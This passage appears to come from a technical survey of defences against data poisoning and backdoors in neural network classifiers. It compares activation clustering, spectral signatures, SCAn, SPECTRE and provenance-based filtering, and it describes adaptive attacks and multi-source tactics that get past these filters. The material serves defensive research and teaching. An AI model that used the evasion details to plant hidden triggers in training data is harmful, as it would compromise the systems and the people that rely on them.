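A score near 1 means the point is much closer to its own cluster than to the other, and a score near 0 means it is about equally close to both. In the earlier example, k-means put photographs A (1, 1), B (2, 1) and C (1, 3) in one cluster and D (8, 8) and E (8, 9) in the other. A's average distance is 1.5 to B and C and 10.3 to D and E, so its score is (10.3 − 1.5) / 10.3 = 0.85. The average score over all five points is also 0.85.

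Scores are much lower in ten dimensions. If k-means cuts a single bell-shaped cloud in half, the halves differ in only one direction, while ordinary variation in the other nine keeps points far apart even within a cluster. A rough calculation gives an average score of about 0.06. Chen and colleagues recommend treating a class as poisoned if it scores above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. They then treat the smaller cluster as the poison, which assumes that the attacker has poisoned less than half of the class.

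The test that takes the most compute is to train a new model without one of the clusters and use it to classify the examples left out. The score is the number of these examples the new model assigns to their given label, divided by the number it assigns to the most common other class. A score below 1 suggests that the cluster is poisoned. For example, if 100 photographs labelled "cat" are left out and the new model classifies 5 as cats and 80 as dogs, the score is 5/80, or about 0.06.

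This is a held-out test, like cross-validation, but clustering first puts the poisoned examples into one fold, so the new model is never trained on the trigger with its false label. Correctly labelled cats with yellow squares would still pass, as they would in ordinary cross-validation.

### Results on digits, traffic signs and film reviews

Chen and colleagues poisoned three datasets, using a different trigger in each. They put a small pattern in the corner of MNIST digits, a sticky note on stop signs from the LISA traffic sign collection, and a signature at the end of film reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes.

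Activation clustering separated poisoned from clean digits with 99.97% accuracy when 10% of each MNIST class was poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels instead was 58.6% accurate, worse than the roughly 90% a defender could get by calling every image clean. Activation clustering made no mistakes on traffic signs and reviews.

The table shows how the three tests scored six of the classes, with and without poison.

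| Class | Smaller cluster, poisoned / clean | Silhouette, poisoned / clean | Retraining score, poisoned / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 15% / 42% | 0.33 / 0.11 | 0 / 8.9 |
| Digit 2 | 15% / 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 8.4 |
| Digit 4 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 | 0 / 15.5 |
| Speed-limit signs | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 3.5 |
| Warning signs | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0 / 5.8 |
| Negative reviews | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 315.5 |

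The retraining test was right every time and by a wide margin. The silhouette score was less reliable, and for warning signs it was the same with and without poison. The size test worked only if the defender chose the limit well, since a limit of 20% would have missed the poisoned warning signs and one of 35% would have flagged the clean 4s.

A class may also contain natural subgroups, which could form the two clusters instead. Chen and colleagues merged the 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and added poisoned 4s, 5s and 6s. The method still separated poisoned from clean images with 99.9% accuracy. The researchers suggest that the network did not need to distinguish 7s, 8s and 9s from each other once they shared a label, but still had to distinguish them from 4s, 5s and 6s.

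After finding the poisoned examples, a defender can delete them and retrain the model from scratch. Chen and colleagues also tried giving the poisoned digits their correct labels and continuing to train the existing model. This took 14 passes through the corrected examples, while training from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset. The error rate on a mixture of clean and triggered digits fell from about a third to at most 1.6% in every class.

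These results are strong, but the attacks were easy to detect. Poison made up at least 9% of every attacked class in the table, and none of the attackers tried to disguise the activations.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry's method gives each example a score instead of splitting the class into clusters. After training a network on the suspect data, the defender treats each class as follows:

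1. Compute the average representation $\bar r$ and subtract it from every representation in the class.
2. Use singular-value decomposition to find the direction $v$ in which the representations vary most.
3. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction,
$$\tau_i = \big((r_i - \bar r) \cdot v\big)^2.$$
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples that the defender thinks the dataset contains.

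The defender then trains a new network on what is left.

The method works if the poison itself creates the direction of greatest variance. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned, and the average poisoned representation lies a distance $\Delta$ from the average clean one. The overall average lies between them, at a distance $\varepsilon\Delta$ from the clean average and $(1-\varepsilon)\Delta$ from the poisoned one. The gap therefore adds to the variance along the line between the groups by

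$$(1-\varepsilon)(\varepsilon\Delta)^2 + \varepsilon\big((1-\varepsilon)\Delta\big)^2 = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2.$$

For example, suppose each representation consists of two numbers. Within each group, the variance is 4 horizontally and 1 vertically. One photograph in ten is poisoned, and the poisoned group's vertical average is 8 higher than the clean group's. The total vertical variance is then $1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 8^2 = 6.76$, which is more than the horizontal variance of 4, so the search picks the vertical direction.

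Because poisoned photographs are a minority, they pull the overall average only slightly towards themselves, leaving it 0.8 above the clean average and 7.2 below the poisoned one. A typical poisoned photograph scores about $7.2^2 = 52$, while clean photographs score 1.6 on average. A clean photograph would have to lie more than six standard deviations from the clean average to score 52.

### How large the gap must be

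Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if

$$\Delta^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is at least as large as the variance of either group in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is below one half. Under this condition, there is a cut-off on the distance along $v$ that less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples exceed and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned ones fall below. With 5% poison, for instance, the cut-off misplaces less than 5% of each group. The result concerns exact distributions, and a version for finite samples replaces the 6 with 10.

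The smaller the poisoned share, the larger the gap must be.

| Poisoned share of the class | Gap that guarantees separation |
|---|---|
| 25% | 4.9σ |
| 10% | 7.7σ |
| 5% | 11.0σ |
| 1% | 24.5σ |
| 0.1% | 77.5σ |

So if an attacker uses a quarter as many poisoned examples, the guarantee requires twice the gap. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-number example it requires a gap of 15.5, but any gap above 5.8 makes the vertical direction the main one.

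In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) planted a backdoor in a face-recognition system with about 50 poisoned images among some 600,000, and it worked more than 90% of the time. The poisoned images were less than 0.01% of the dataset, but the spectral method searches one class at a time, and 50 images could be a sizeable share of the photographs of one person.

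Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They made 18 backdoors by adding a small mark to images from one class and labelling them as another. They tested each backdoor with 250 and with 500 poisoned images, for a total of 36 runs. Before filtering, the attacks succeeded between 74% and 99.9% of the time. The filter removed every poisoned image in 20 runs and missed 57 of 250 in the worst run. After retraining, each attack's success rate was within 1.5 percentage points of the rate for a model trained on clean data.

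The networks' representations changed much as the formula predicts. For clean cat images, the three largest singular values, which measure the spread along the three main directions, were 1,017, 892 and 878. With marked car images added to the class, they were 1,884, 1,031 and 914. The poison apparently added a new main direction, which moved the old first and second directions to second and third.

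Two simpler scores, the length of each representation and its position along a random direction, did not separate the groups well enough. Researchers still use the spectral score to test new attacks. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack Against Quantum Neural Networks* (2026), three older attacks scored between 0.17 and 0.29 on MNIST, compared with 0.12 for a clean reference.

The filter discards many clean images along with the poison because the defender does not know which class is under attack and so removes the same number from each. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it removes at least 14 clean images for every poisoned one. This did little harm to accuracy on ordinary test images, which stayed at about 92% to 93%. The defender must also estimate fairly accurately how much poison to expect. A defender who expected at most 100 poisoned images would remove 150 images from each class,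 so if 500 were poisoned, at least 350 of those would remain.

### Measuring the clean variation

The spectral method fails when the clean examples vary more in some other direction than the whole set varies along the gap between the clean and poisoned groups. If the gap in the two-number example is 4 instead of 8, the vertical variance is only $1 + 0.09 \times 16 = 2.44$. The direction of greatest variance is then horizontal, and the poisoned photographs look like the others in that direction. Removing the highest-scoring photographs would catch no more poison than removing photographs at random.

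Rescaling the data can solve this problem. If the defender divides the horizontal positions by 2, the clean photographs' standard deviation in that direction, their variance becomes 1 in both directions. The vertical variance is still 2.44, so the poison stands out again. Statisticians call this whitening. The general formula is

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(r - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the clean representations and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in every direction.

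But the defender doesn't know which examples are clean. If the covariance comes from the whole class, it includes the variance that the poison added. Dividing the vertical positions by $\sqrt{2.44}$ then makes the total variance 1 in both directions, which removes the signal the method relies on. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) analyses such a case. Whitening with an ordinary covariance estimate leaves the main direction equally likely to point anywhere, so in high dimensions it will almost certainly miss the poison.

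The defender therefore needs an estimate of the covariance of the clean examples that the poison has not distorted. SCAn gets this estimate from a trusted set, and SPECTRE computes it from the suspect class.

### SCAn: borrowing the variation from other classes

Tang and colleagues' method, the Statistical Contamination Analyzer or SCAn, treats each representation as the sum of two parts,

$$r = \mu_t + e,$$

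where $\mu_t$ is the identity of class $t$ and $e$ is the variation of the individual image. In face recognition, the identity is the person, and the variation is the pose, the lighting and the expression. SCAn assumes that the variation has the same distribution in every class, because everyone can smile or turn their head. A small trusted set drawn from many classes can then supply the covariance $S$ of the variation for all of them.

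For each class, SCAn compares two explanations. One is that the class is a single group with centre $\mu_t$. The other is that it is a mixture of two groups with different centres, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, but the same variation. To find the two groups, the algorithm starts with a random split, then alternately estimates the centres and reassigns each image until the groups stop changing. It then computes how much better two groups fit than one:

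$$J_t = \sum_{r} \Big[ (r-\mu_t)^\top S^{-1} (r-\mu_t) - (r-\mu_{j})^\top S^{-1} (r-\mu_{j}) \Big],$$

where $\mu_j$ is the centre of the group that $r$ belongs to. The matrix $S^{-1}$ has the same effect as whitening, because it measures distances relative to ordinary variation.

In a class of 100 photographs with 10 poisoned ones four standard deviations away from the rest, splitting off the poisoned ones gives $J = 100 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 4^2 = 144$. A clean class would still score about 64, because cutting one bell-shaped group in half also improves the fit. SCAn therefore flags classes whose scores are far above the median across classes.

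Tang and colleagues designed SCAn for backdoors that work only on images from a particular class, such as a trigger that makes a face-recognition system identify one employee as the chief executive but has no effect on photos of anyone else. The network's output must then depend on the person as well as the trigger, and the representations of poisoned and clean images overlap much more than they do with a backdoor that works on any image.

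Activation clustering and SCAn were tested on well over a thousand poisoned GTSRB models for each kind of trigger, with each method adjusted to detect 95% of the poisoned classes. Neither method wrongly flagged any clean classes when the triggers were ordinary. When the triggers were class-specific, activation clustering wrongly flagged 77.5% of the clean classes and SCAn flagged 0.15%. On CIFAR-10, the rates for class-specific triggers were 21.1% for activation clustering and 0% for SCAn.

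SCAn does not require an estimate of how many examples are poisoned. When the researchers used it to check images one at a time as they arrived, it needed about 50 poisoned ones before it could reliably detect more. It also needs most classes to be clean, because it compares each class with the rest. With a trusted set equal to 1% of the training data, it began to miss some poisoned classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers, each aimed at a different class. More trusted data helped as long as fewer than half of the classes were poisoned. On ImageNet, poisoning more than half of the classes reduced the attack's success rate from 99.3% to 58.4%. It also reduced the model's accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1%, which a defender might notice.

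SCAn worked in one test with a trusted set as small as 0.3% of the dataset, and in another with up to 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class poisoned. The researchers also ran an automated search for a trigger that would lower SCAn's score. The search failed after 10,000 attempts, which took a month on two graphics processors, though a better search might have succeeded.

The assumption that all classes vary in the same way suits faces and traffic signs. It seems less natural for CIFAR-10 classes such as ships and frogs, but SCAn worked there too. The assumption can also be wrong for faces. Classes for people with both baby and adult photographs scored higher than other clean classes, though still well below the poisoned ones.

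### SPECTRE: estimating the variation from poisoned data

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) estimates the average and covariance of the clean examples in the suspect class without a trusted set. It uses an algorithm that limits the influence of a poisoned minority.

The algorithm assumes that clean representations follow a roughly Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. It starts with the ordinary covariance and searches for a combination of squares and products of the features that varies more than it would under that distribution. If it finds one, it removes the examples with the most extreme values and estimates the covariance again, repeating until no such combination is left.

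Accurate estimates need far more data than a typical class provides. In the experiments, each representation had 4,096 numbers, but each class had only about 5,000 clean images. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the representations to 100 or fewer main directions, automatically choosing the number for each dataset. Across the attacks tested, always using 20 directions removed 76.5% of the poison on average but none in the worst case. Choosing the number automatically removed 98.2% on average and 87.1% in the worst case.

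After whitening, SPECTRE gives each example a score that combines several directions:

$$\tau = \frac{z^\top Q z}{\operatorname{tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert - 1}\right),$$

where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of the whitened data and $I$ is the identity matrix. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives every direction equal weight, and a very large $\alpha$ counts only the main direction, as the spectral method does. Hayase and colleagues use 4. In the two-number example with a gap of 4, this puts about 98% of the weight on the vertical direction. If the attacker used two triggers that shifted the representations in two different directions, both would get substantial weight.

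The table gives the results for a backdoor in CIFAR-10 whose trigger was a single coloured pixel. The attacker added photographs of trucks marked with this pixel to the 5,000 images in the deer class. Each cell shows how often the attack succeeded after filtering and retraining, followed in brackets by the number of poisoned images removed.

| Poisoned images | No filter | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
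|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 82.0% (375) | 0.4% (471) | 0.0% (500) |
| 250 | 89.0% | 90.4% (54) | 88.0% (103) | 0.1% (249) |
| 125 | 62.7% | 84.2% (11) | 83.4% (0) | 0.0% (122) |
| 62 | 33.1% | 29.7% (2) | 51.9% (0) | 0.0% (59) |

The spectral method worked less well when fewer images were poisoned, as the separation condition would suggest. With 125 poisoned images, it removed only clean deer images, and the retrained model was more vulnerable than one trained with no filter. Tran and colleagues had reported much better results with 250 poisoned images, but they used different classes and triggers. The comparison also changed the original activation clustering method. The researchers specified which cluster contained more poison, then removed a fixed number of randomly chosen images from that cluster.

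Robust estimation accounted for much of SPECTRE's advantage. In a test with 125 poisoned images, the full method removed 124. A version that whitened with the ordinary covariance instead of a robust estimate removed 51, and a version without whitening removed none.

SPECTRE also worked on clean-label poison, in which the attacker altered photographs of deer to make them harder to recognise and then added a pattern to the corners. It removed every poisoned image when there were 62 or 125 of them, while the spectral method removed at most 28. If the attacker had added only the pattern, the images might be harder to find, because the network could still recognise the deer and would rely less on the pattern.

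Like the spectral method, SPECTRE requires a rough estimate of how many examples are poisoned. It uses this number to estimate the covariance, then removes 1.5 times that many examples. Hayase and colleagues supplied the true number in these experiments, which no real defender would have. SPECTRE finds the target class itself by running on every class and choosing the one with the highest average score after whitening. It chose correctly for every attack that succeeded more than a third of the time without a filter.

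Results were more mixed for nine other pairs of classes. With one trigger, SPECTRE removed at least 94% of the poisoned images for every pair. With 125 poisoned images divided among three triggers, it removed 108 or more for four of the pairs, but one or none for three others. For one of those three, the attack succeeded 67% of the time after filtering, compared with 53% without a filter. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network had merged the clean and poisoned representations before the layer they examined.

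## What happens when poisoned examples do not form their own cluster?

Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SCAn and SPECTRE all rely on a backdoored model representing poisoned examples differently from clean ones with the same label. Researchers call this the latent separability assumption, because the difference should appear in the model's latent (internal) representations. If it holds, the class under attack contains two clusters and every other class contains one. Qi and colleagues confirmed that it holds for a wide range of existing attacks, then designed two adaptive attacks to break it.

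### Eight attacks against four filters

In the main test, each attack planted 150 poisoned photographs among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, making up about 3% of the class under attack. Six of the attacks came from earlier research. Qi and colleagues scored each filter by its elimination rate (recall) and its sacrifice rate (false positive rate).

The set-up favoured the defences. The researchers ran the spectral method and SPECTRE with the true amount of poisoned data as an input. They also trained models with and without random changes to the images, such as flips, and reported whichever result was better for the defence.

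Each cell for a filter in the table gives the elimination rate, with the attack success rate after filtering and retraining in brackets. All figures are averages over three runs, and all except the silhouette scores are percentages.

| Attack | Silhouette score | Success, no filter | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.47 | 99.9 | 98.0 (1.3) | 100 (1.1) | 99.1 (1.0) | 100 (0.8) |
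| Faint overlaid picture | 0.26 | 89.0 | 53.8 (58.6) | 0 (87.8) | 0 (87.8) | 96.4 (5.7) |
| Invisible trigger, different for each image | 0.39 | 95.3 | 63.5 (1.1) | 0 (95.3) | 91.8 (0.9) | 100 (1.0) |
| Dynamic trigger, also different for each image | 0.44 | 97.5 | 87.8 (72.4) | 30.6 (69.7) | 62.9 (46.3) | 99.8 (7.7) |
| Clean-label | 0.40 | 93.6 | 94.4 (40.8) | 33.3 (62.2) | 66.7 (32.9) | 100 (1.6) |
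| Class-specific trigger | 0.29 | 96.5 | 62.9 (96.4) | 33.1 (65.2) | 100 (0.5) | 100 (1.7) |
| Adaptive, overlaid picture | 0.11 | 76.5 | 13.3 (62.0) | 0 (76.0) | 0 (78.2) | 6.9 (69.0) |
| Adaptive, patches | 0.09 | 97.5 | 10.0 (93.1) | 0 (97.5) | 0 (97.5) | 0 (94.8) |

SPECTRE removed at least 96.4% of the poison from every earlier attack, along with only about 0.2% of the clean images. Against the two adaptive attacks, it removed 6.9% and 0% of the poison, and the backdoors still worked 69.0% and 94.8% of the time after retraining. SPECTRE removes 225 images from the class it finds most suspicious. Picking 225 images at random from the attacked class would have caught about 4% of the poison, so SPECTRE did little better than chance against one adaptive attack and worse than chance against the other.

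Qi and colleagues computed the silhouette scores from the true groups of clean and poisoned images, not from clusters that k-means found. The six earlier attacks scored between 0.26 and 0.47, while the adaptive attacks scored about 0.1.

Activation clustering also removed none of the poison from two earlier attacks, the faint overlaid picture and the invisible trigger, and it removed no clean images either. In this experiment it deleted any cluster containing less than 35% of its class, so k-means must have split the attacked class into two large groups instead of isolating the 3% that was poison. When Qi and colleagues doubled the poison to 300 images, activation clustering removed 85.3% of the overlaid-picture poison but still none of the invisible-trigger poison.

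Some of the averages probably combine runs where the filter worked perfectly with runs where it failed. Activation clustering removed 33.3% of the clean-label poison on average, and the attack then succeeded 62.2% of the time. If the filter had worked perfectly in one run and failed in the other two, the average success rate would be about two-thirds of 93.6%, or 62.4%. A defender who filters a dataset once would then either remove all the poison or fail to stop the attack.

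Removing most of the poison did not always stop the attack. The spectral method removed 94.4% of the clean-label poison, leaving about eight images on average, but the backdoor still worked 40.8% of the time. In the invisible-trigger attack, the method left about 55 poisoned images, yet the backdoor almost never worked.

Two further tests suggest that the adaptive design caused SPECTRE's failure. When Qi and colleagues used the same patches without the adaptive design, SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poison. The adaptive attacks had altered more images in total than the 150 counted as poison, so they also ran earlier attacks with 300 altered images each. SPECTRE removed at least 98.7% of that poison.

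### Why poison usually separates

A backdoor can work without a large gap between the representations of clean and poisoned examples.

Suppose a representation has two numbers, and the last layer outputs "cat" whenever the first is larger than the second. Clean cats average (6, 2). If dogs with a yellow square average (12, 2), the model classifies them as cats, and a clustering method can look for the gap of 6 between the two averages. If they average (6.5, 2.5), the model still classifies them as cats, but the gap is only about 0.7.

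Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for why models usually leave a large gap between poisoned and clean examples. One, which follows Tran and colleagues, is that the model amplifies the trigger's signal until it outweighs everything else in the picture. The other is that the model learns a shortcut ("yellow square means cat") unrelated to how it recognises real cats, so it does not have to represent the two kinds of example alike. The adaptive attacks discourage both behaviours, which leads the model to combine the trigger with the ordinary content of the picture.

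Separation also depends on how the defender trains the model. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) tested two simple backdoors on networks already trained on other data. Training the whole network further on the poisoned dataset produced a clear boundary between clean and poisoned examples. When only the final part was trained, many clean examples had losses as low as the poisoned ones, and the two kinds were indistinguishable.

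The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that researchers have observed poisoned examples separating from genuine ones in many attacks with wrong labels. Clean-label poison can lie on or near the region genuine examples occupy, where simple spectral filters tend to miss it.

### Failures that nobody planned

Filters that rely on poisoned examples being separate from clean ones can fail even when the attacker hasn't tried to prevent that separation. On the GTSRB traffic signs, SPECTRE removed all the poison from the small-patch attack but none from the overlaid-picture, dynamic and class-specific attacks. Without a filter, those three backdoors worked between 86% and 100% of the time. The older spectral method removed 71% to 98% of the poison from these three attacks, but it also discarded about 18% of the clean images. SPECTRE may have filtered the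 wrong one of GTSRB's 43 classes.

On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, activation clustering and SCAn removed none of the poison from any attack. SPECTRE removed all of the poison from the two earlier attacks and none from the two adaptive ones.

A model may also learn other features that separate the examples more strongly than the trigger does. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) studied a model that transcribes speech and estimates the speaker's gender, age and emotion. They attacked each of the four tasks in turn, using a typewriter click as the trigger, and did not try to disguise the representations. The backdoors worked 94% to 99% of the time with the model's default audio component.

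Activation clustering with two clusters missed the poison in all four tasks. In three of them, it mostly divided the recordings by the speaker's gender. When age was the target, for example, one cluster was 98% male and 35% poisoned. In the attack on gender, the poisoned recordings were men labelled as women, so dividing by gender would have exposed them, but the clusters did not follow gender in that task.

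With four clusters, the method isolated the poison in every task. Fortier and colleagues found that number by trial and error, and they could check it because they had planted the poison themselves. A defender would not know how many clusters to use or which one to delete. In the emotion task, one cluster consisted mostly of people saying the same sentence, "It's eleven o'clock".

In another kind of attack, called all-to-all, the trigger moves each class to the next one, so that a cat with the trigger becomes a dog and a dog becomes a frog. The model must still recognise the animal to give the attacker's answer, so it has no simple shortcut to learn. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested seven such attacks on CIFAR-10, and activation clustering found almost none of the poison in any of them. When the trigger was a patch, clean and poisoned images separated in the early and middle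 layers, but less clearly in the late layers, which activation clustering uses.

FLARE collects unusually high or low values from every hidden layer and splits the whole dataset into two clusters. It then tightens the standard for how close together a cluster's examples must be, and treats the cluster that holds together better as poison. In the paper that introduced it, FLARE removed at least 95.8% of the poison from the seven all-to-all attacks, with a false positive rate of at most 0.3%. So an attack that leaves no cluster in the last hidden layer may still leave one elsewhere.

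These tests poisoned 10% of the dataset, compared with 0.3% in those of Qi and colleagues, which makes some of the older methods' failures hard to interpret. Hou and colleagues report that activation clustering found none of the poison in an ordinary overlaid-picture attack. But 10% of CIFAR-10 is as many images as a whole class, so the attacked class would be about half poison, and the smaller cluster could easily be the clean one. The filter did remove about 6% of all the clean images in that test.

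### What hiding costs the attacker

In Qi and colleagues' attacks, the poisoned and clean images overlapped much more than in the earlier attacks, but a difference was still visible when the researchers used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to draw the best straight boundary between the two groups. A defender does not have that knowledge, but a better method might find the boundary without it. Other researchers have made the groups indistinguishable by controlling how the victim trains the model. Qi and colleagues left open whether an attacker could do so by changing only the data.

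Hiding the poison can also weaken the attack. Without a filter, the ordinary overlaid-picture attack succeeded 89.0% of the time and the adaptive version 76.5%. As the researchers strengthened one part of the adaptive design, SPECTRE's elimination rate fell from 67% to zero, while the attack's success rate fell from 89% to 74%. At the strongest setting, the attack succeeded only 56.5% of the time. The patch attack weakened much less on CIFAR-10, where the adaptive version still succeeded 97.5% of the time.

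These attacks also depend on the number of poisoned images. With 50, the adaptive overlaid-picture attack succeeded only 18.1% of the time. With 1,000, the filters began to detect both adaptive attacks again, because the model readily learns a pattern that recurs so often. An attacker must therefore use enough poison to plant the backdoor but not so much that the trigger stands out. There is still a usable range, since 150 images were enough for both attacks.

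The attacks target only defences that rely on poisoned and clean examples having separate representations. Neural Cleanse, which searches a trained model for possible triggers and then trains the model to ignore them, cut the adaptive patch attack's success rate to 2.2% but left the adaptive overlaid-picture attack's at 72.4%.

*TraceGuard* argues that defenders should look for properties that poisoned examples cannot lose without substantially weakening the attack. The silhouette score does not appear to measure such a property, because the adaptive patch attack had the lowest score in the comparison and kept nearly all its strength.

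### What does a fair test require?

Developers usually choose the attacks they test their defence on. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed how researchers had evaluated backdoor defences in 183 papers, nearly all of them from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker. Yet in the introduction, they write that researchers "almost never" test against attackers who know the defence, which is hard to reconcile with their own count.

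Researchers evaluated more than 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the more challenging ImageNet. The five most common attacks all dated from 2021 or earlier. Most of the attacks in the papers used wrong labels and visible triggers. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) points out that public benchmarks mostly stay the same after release, so developers can tune a defence to the attacks in a benchmark and make it look more robust than it is.

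Abad and colleagues also tested about 15 defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They ran more than 3,000 experiments, of which 2,798 succeeded. One of the defences was Jin, Sun and Rinard's incompatibility clustering, which had stopped most small-patch attacks on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, a small-patch attack still succeeded 93.8% of the time after that filter, averaged over the settings tested.

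That comparison is harsher than it looks because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. An attacker who poisons 5% of the dataset and gives all the poison one label adds 2,500 images to that class. The poison then outnumbers the clean images five to one, so methods that look for a suspicious minority can't be expected to work. The lowest poisoning rate, 0.5%, is a fairer test, although poison could still make up about a third of the class. At that rate, the attacks succeeded 56% of the time on average after incompatibility clustering and 41% after spectral signatures.

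A defence can also do well on one dataset and badly on another. Meta-Sift was the only defence that worked on ImageNet, where it kept accuracy at about 71% and attack success below 1%. On CIFAR-100, models trained with it were only about 12% accurate. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they acknowledge probably made some defences look worse than they are. But a defender facing an unknown attack would also struggle to choose better settings.

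The review recommends testing different kinds of attack instead of many similar ones, giving every defence the same amount of tuning, and repeating each experiment. When Abad and colleagues ran one attack ten times, its success rate varied widely under more than half of the defences. The results of activation clustering and SCAn also seem to have varied between runs on CIFAR-10.

A fair test should also include clean data, but most of the reviewed papers did not discuss this. When Qi and colleagues ran the spectral method on CIFAR-10 with no poison, the filter still discarded 15% of the images. Running time matters for large datasets, but only about 5% of the papers reported it. Incompatibility clustering and some other defences did not always finish within ten hours.

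The review's experiments used only images, tested fewer than one in ten of the defences it surveyed, and left out activation clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE. The comparison by Qi and colleagues is more informative about those three because it covered adaptive attacks, three datasets and several network designs.

Testing a defence only against adaptive attacks is not enough. Abad and colleagues found that some defences failed against simple attacks that researchers consider too easy to be worth testing. SPECTRE's results on traffic signs show that a filter can also fail against older attacks that it stopped almost completely on another dataset.

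## How much do trusted examples and records of origin help?

Eight cat photographs with the same yellow square could come from an attacker or from a cat shelter that stamps its pictures. If the files are identical in both cases, a method that uses only the dataset must classify them the same way in both, so it will be wrong in one of them. Better clustering can't fix this, so the defender needs information from outside the dataset, such as a record of who supplied each photograph or a few examples that someone has checked.

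### Testing everything from one source together

*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposes using records of origin to decide which examples to test together. The method assumes that the attacker wants to lower the model's accuracy, controls some but not all of the sources, and can't forge the records.

Their follow-up paper, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, gives the example of a regulator that places sensors around factories to learn how emissions affect air quality. A factory manager could release a harmful chemical next to the sensors on days with clean air, so the model doesn't link the chemical to pollution. But if each sensor signs its readings cryptographically, the manager can't make them appear to come from another factory.

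The first version of the method needs some trusted data:

1. Sort the untrusted examples into groups by source, such as a sensor or a user account.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted examples and another on all of them except one group.
3. Test both models on the trusted examples. If the model trained without the group does better, discard the group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other group.

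RONI makes the same comparison for one example at a time. Testing a whole group combines effects that are too small to notice individually, and it takes less compute. With 1,000 readings from ten sensors, testing by sensor takes ten comparisons instead of 1,000.

The second version works without any trusted data. The defender splits each source's examples between a training set and an evaluation set, then trains models with and without each source as before. When testing a source, the defender also leaves its examples out of the evaluation set, so that any poisoned ones can't skew the result. Baracaldo and colleagues showed this by adding poisoned points from one source to 200 genuine ones. When that source's points stayed in the evaluation set, removing them from training lowered accuracy from 82% to 78%, which made the source look useful. When the researchers removed its points from the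 evaluation set too, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%.

### Results by source

Baracaldo and colleagues compared the first version with an improved form of RONI on simulated data with two classes. The table shows the final model's accuracy, in percent, when each device contributed 50 examples.

| Compromised devices | No poison | No filter | Filter by source | RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.1 | 85.8 | 83.4 | 89.0 |
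| 20% | 93.0 | 62.1 | 72.8 | 65.9 |
| 30% | 92.6 | 50.2 | 73.0 | 50.6 |
| 50% | 92.5 | 50.0 | 83.3 | 50.0 |
| 70% | 91.4 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 50.0 |

RONI hardly helped once 30% of the devices were compromised, while filtering by source recovered much of the lost accuracy. But when only 10% were compromised, filtering by source did worse than no filter. It accepts or rejects examples in whole groups, so wrongly rejecting one honest device removes 50 good examples.

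The follow-up paper tries to reduce such mistakes by first measuring how much accuracy changes when the defender adds a group of trusted examples. The filter then rejects a source only if its effect on accuracy is clearly worse than that normal range. Baracaldo and colleagues report that, with this change and 300 trusted examples, the method generally improved the final model even when 70% of the data was poison. The version without trusted data stopped helping once poison reached 25%.

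These trusted sets were large for the size of the problem. In a test on handwritten digits, the researchers used 120 trusted images to clean 120 training images. They did not check how well a model trained on the trusted images alone would have done.

The accuracy test would also miss most backdoors, because they barely affect accuracy on ordinary examples. But if one account had supplied all eight cats with yellow squares, a reviewer could see this in the records and ask the account's owner about them.

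### Attackers with many sources

Without trusted data, two compromised sources can keep each other from being detected. Baracaldo and colleagues simulated a case in which source A's points shifted the model's decision boundary, and source B's points lay between the true boundary and the shifted one. Removing A moved the model's boundary back towards the true one, so its predictions no longer matched B's labels. Measured accuracy fell from 89% to 78%, so A appeared honest. Source B can also place its points to make an honest source appear harmful.

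In both cases, B's own points still look suspicious. The researchers therefore suggest rechecking the other sources each time the filter rejects one. This can increase the number of comparisons from $k$ to about $k^2$ for $k$ sources, so 1,000 sensors could require about a million. Testing the sources closest to the shifted boundary first would save some of that work.

An attacker who can open accounts freely could avoid the group test by sending one poisoned example from each account. Every group would then contain a single example, and the method would have the same weakness as RONI. The defender would need to group examples by something harder to acquire in large numbers, such as a payment method or a physical location. A compromised source could also mix poison with good data, but the experiments did not test this because each simulated device sent either only poison or only good data.

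### Training a model to get clean data wrong

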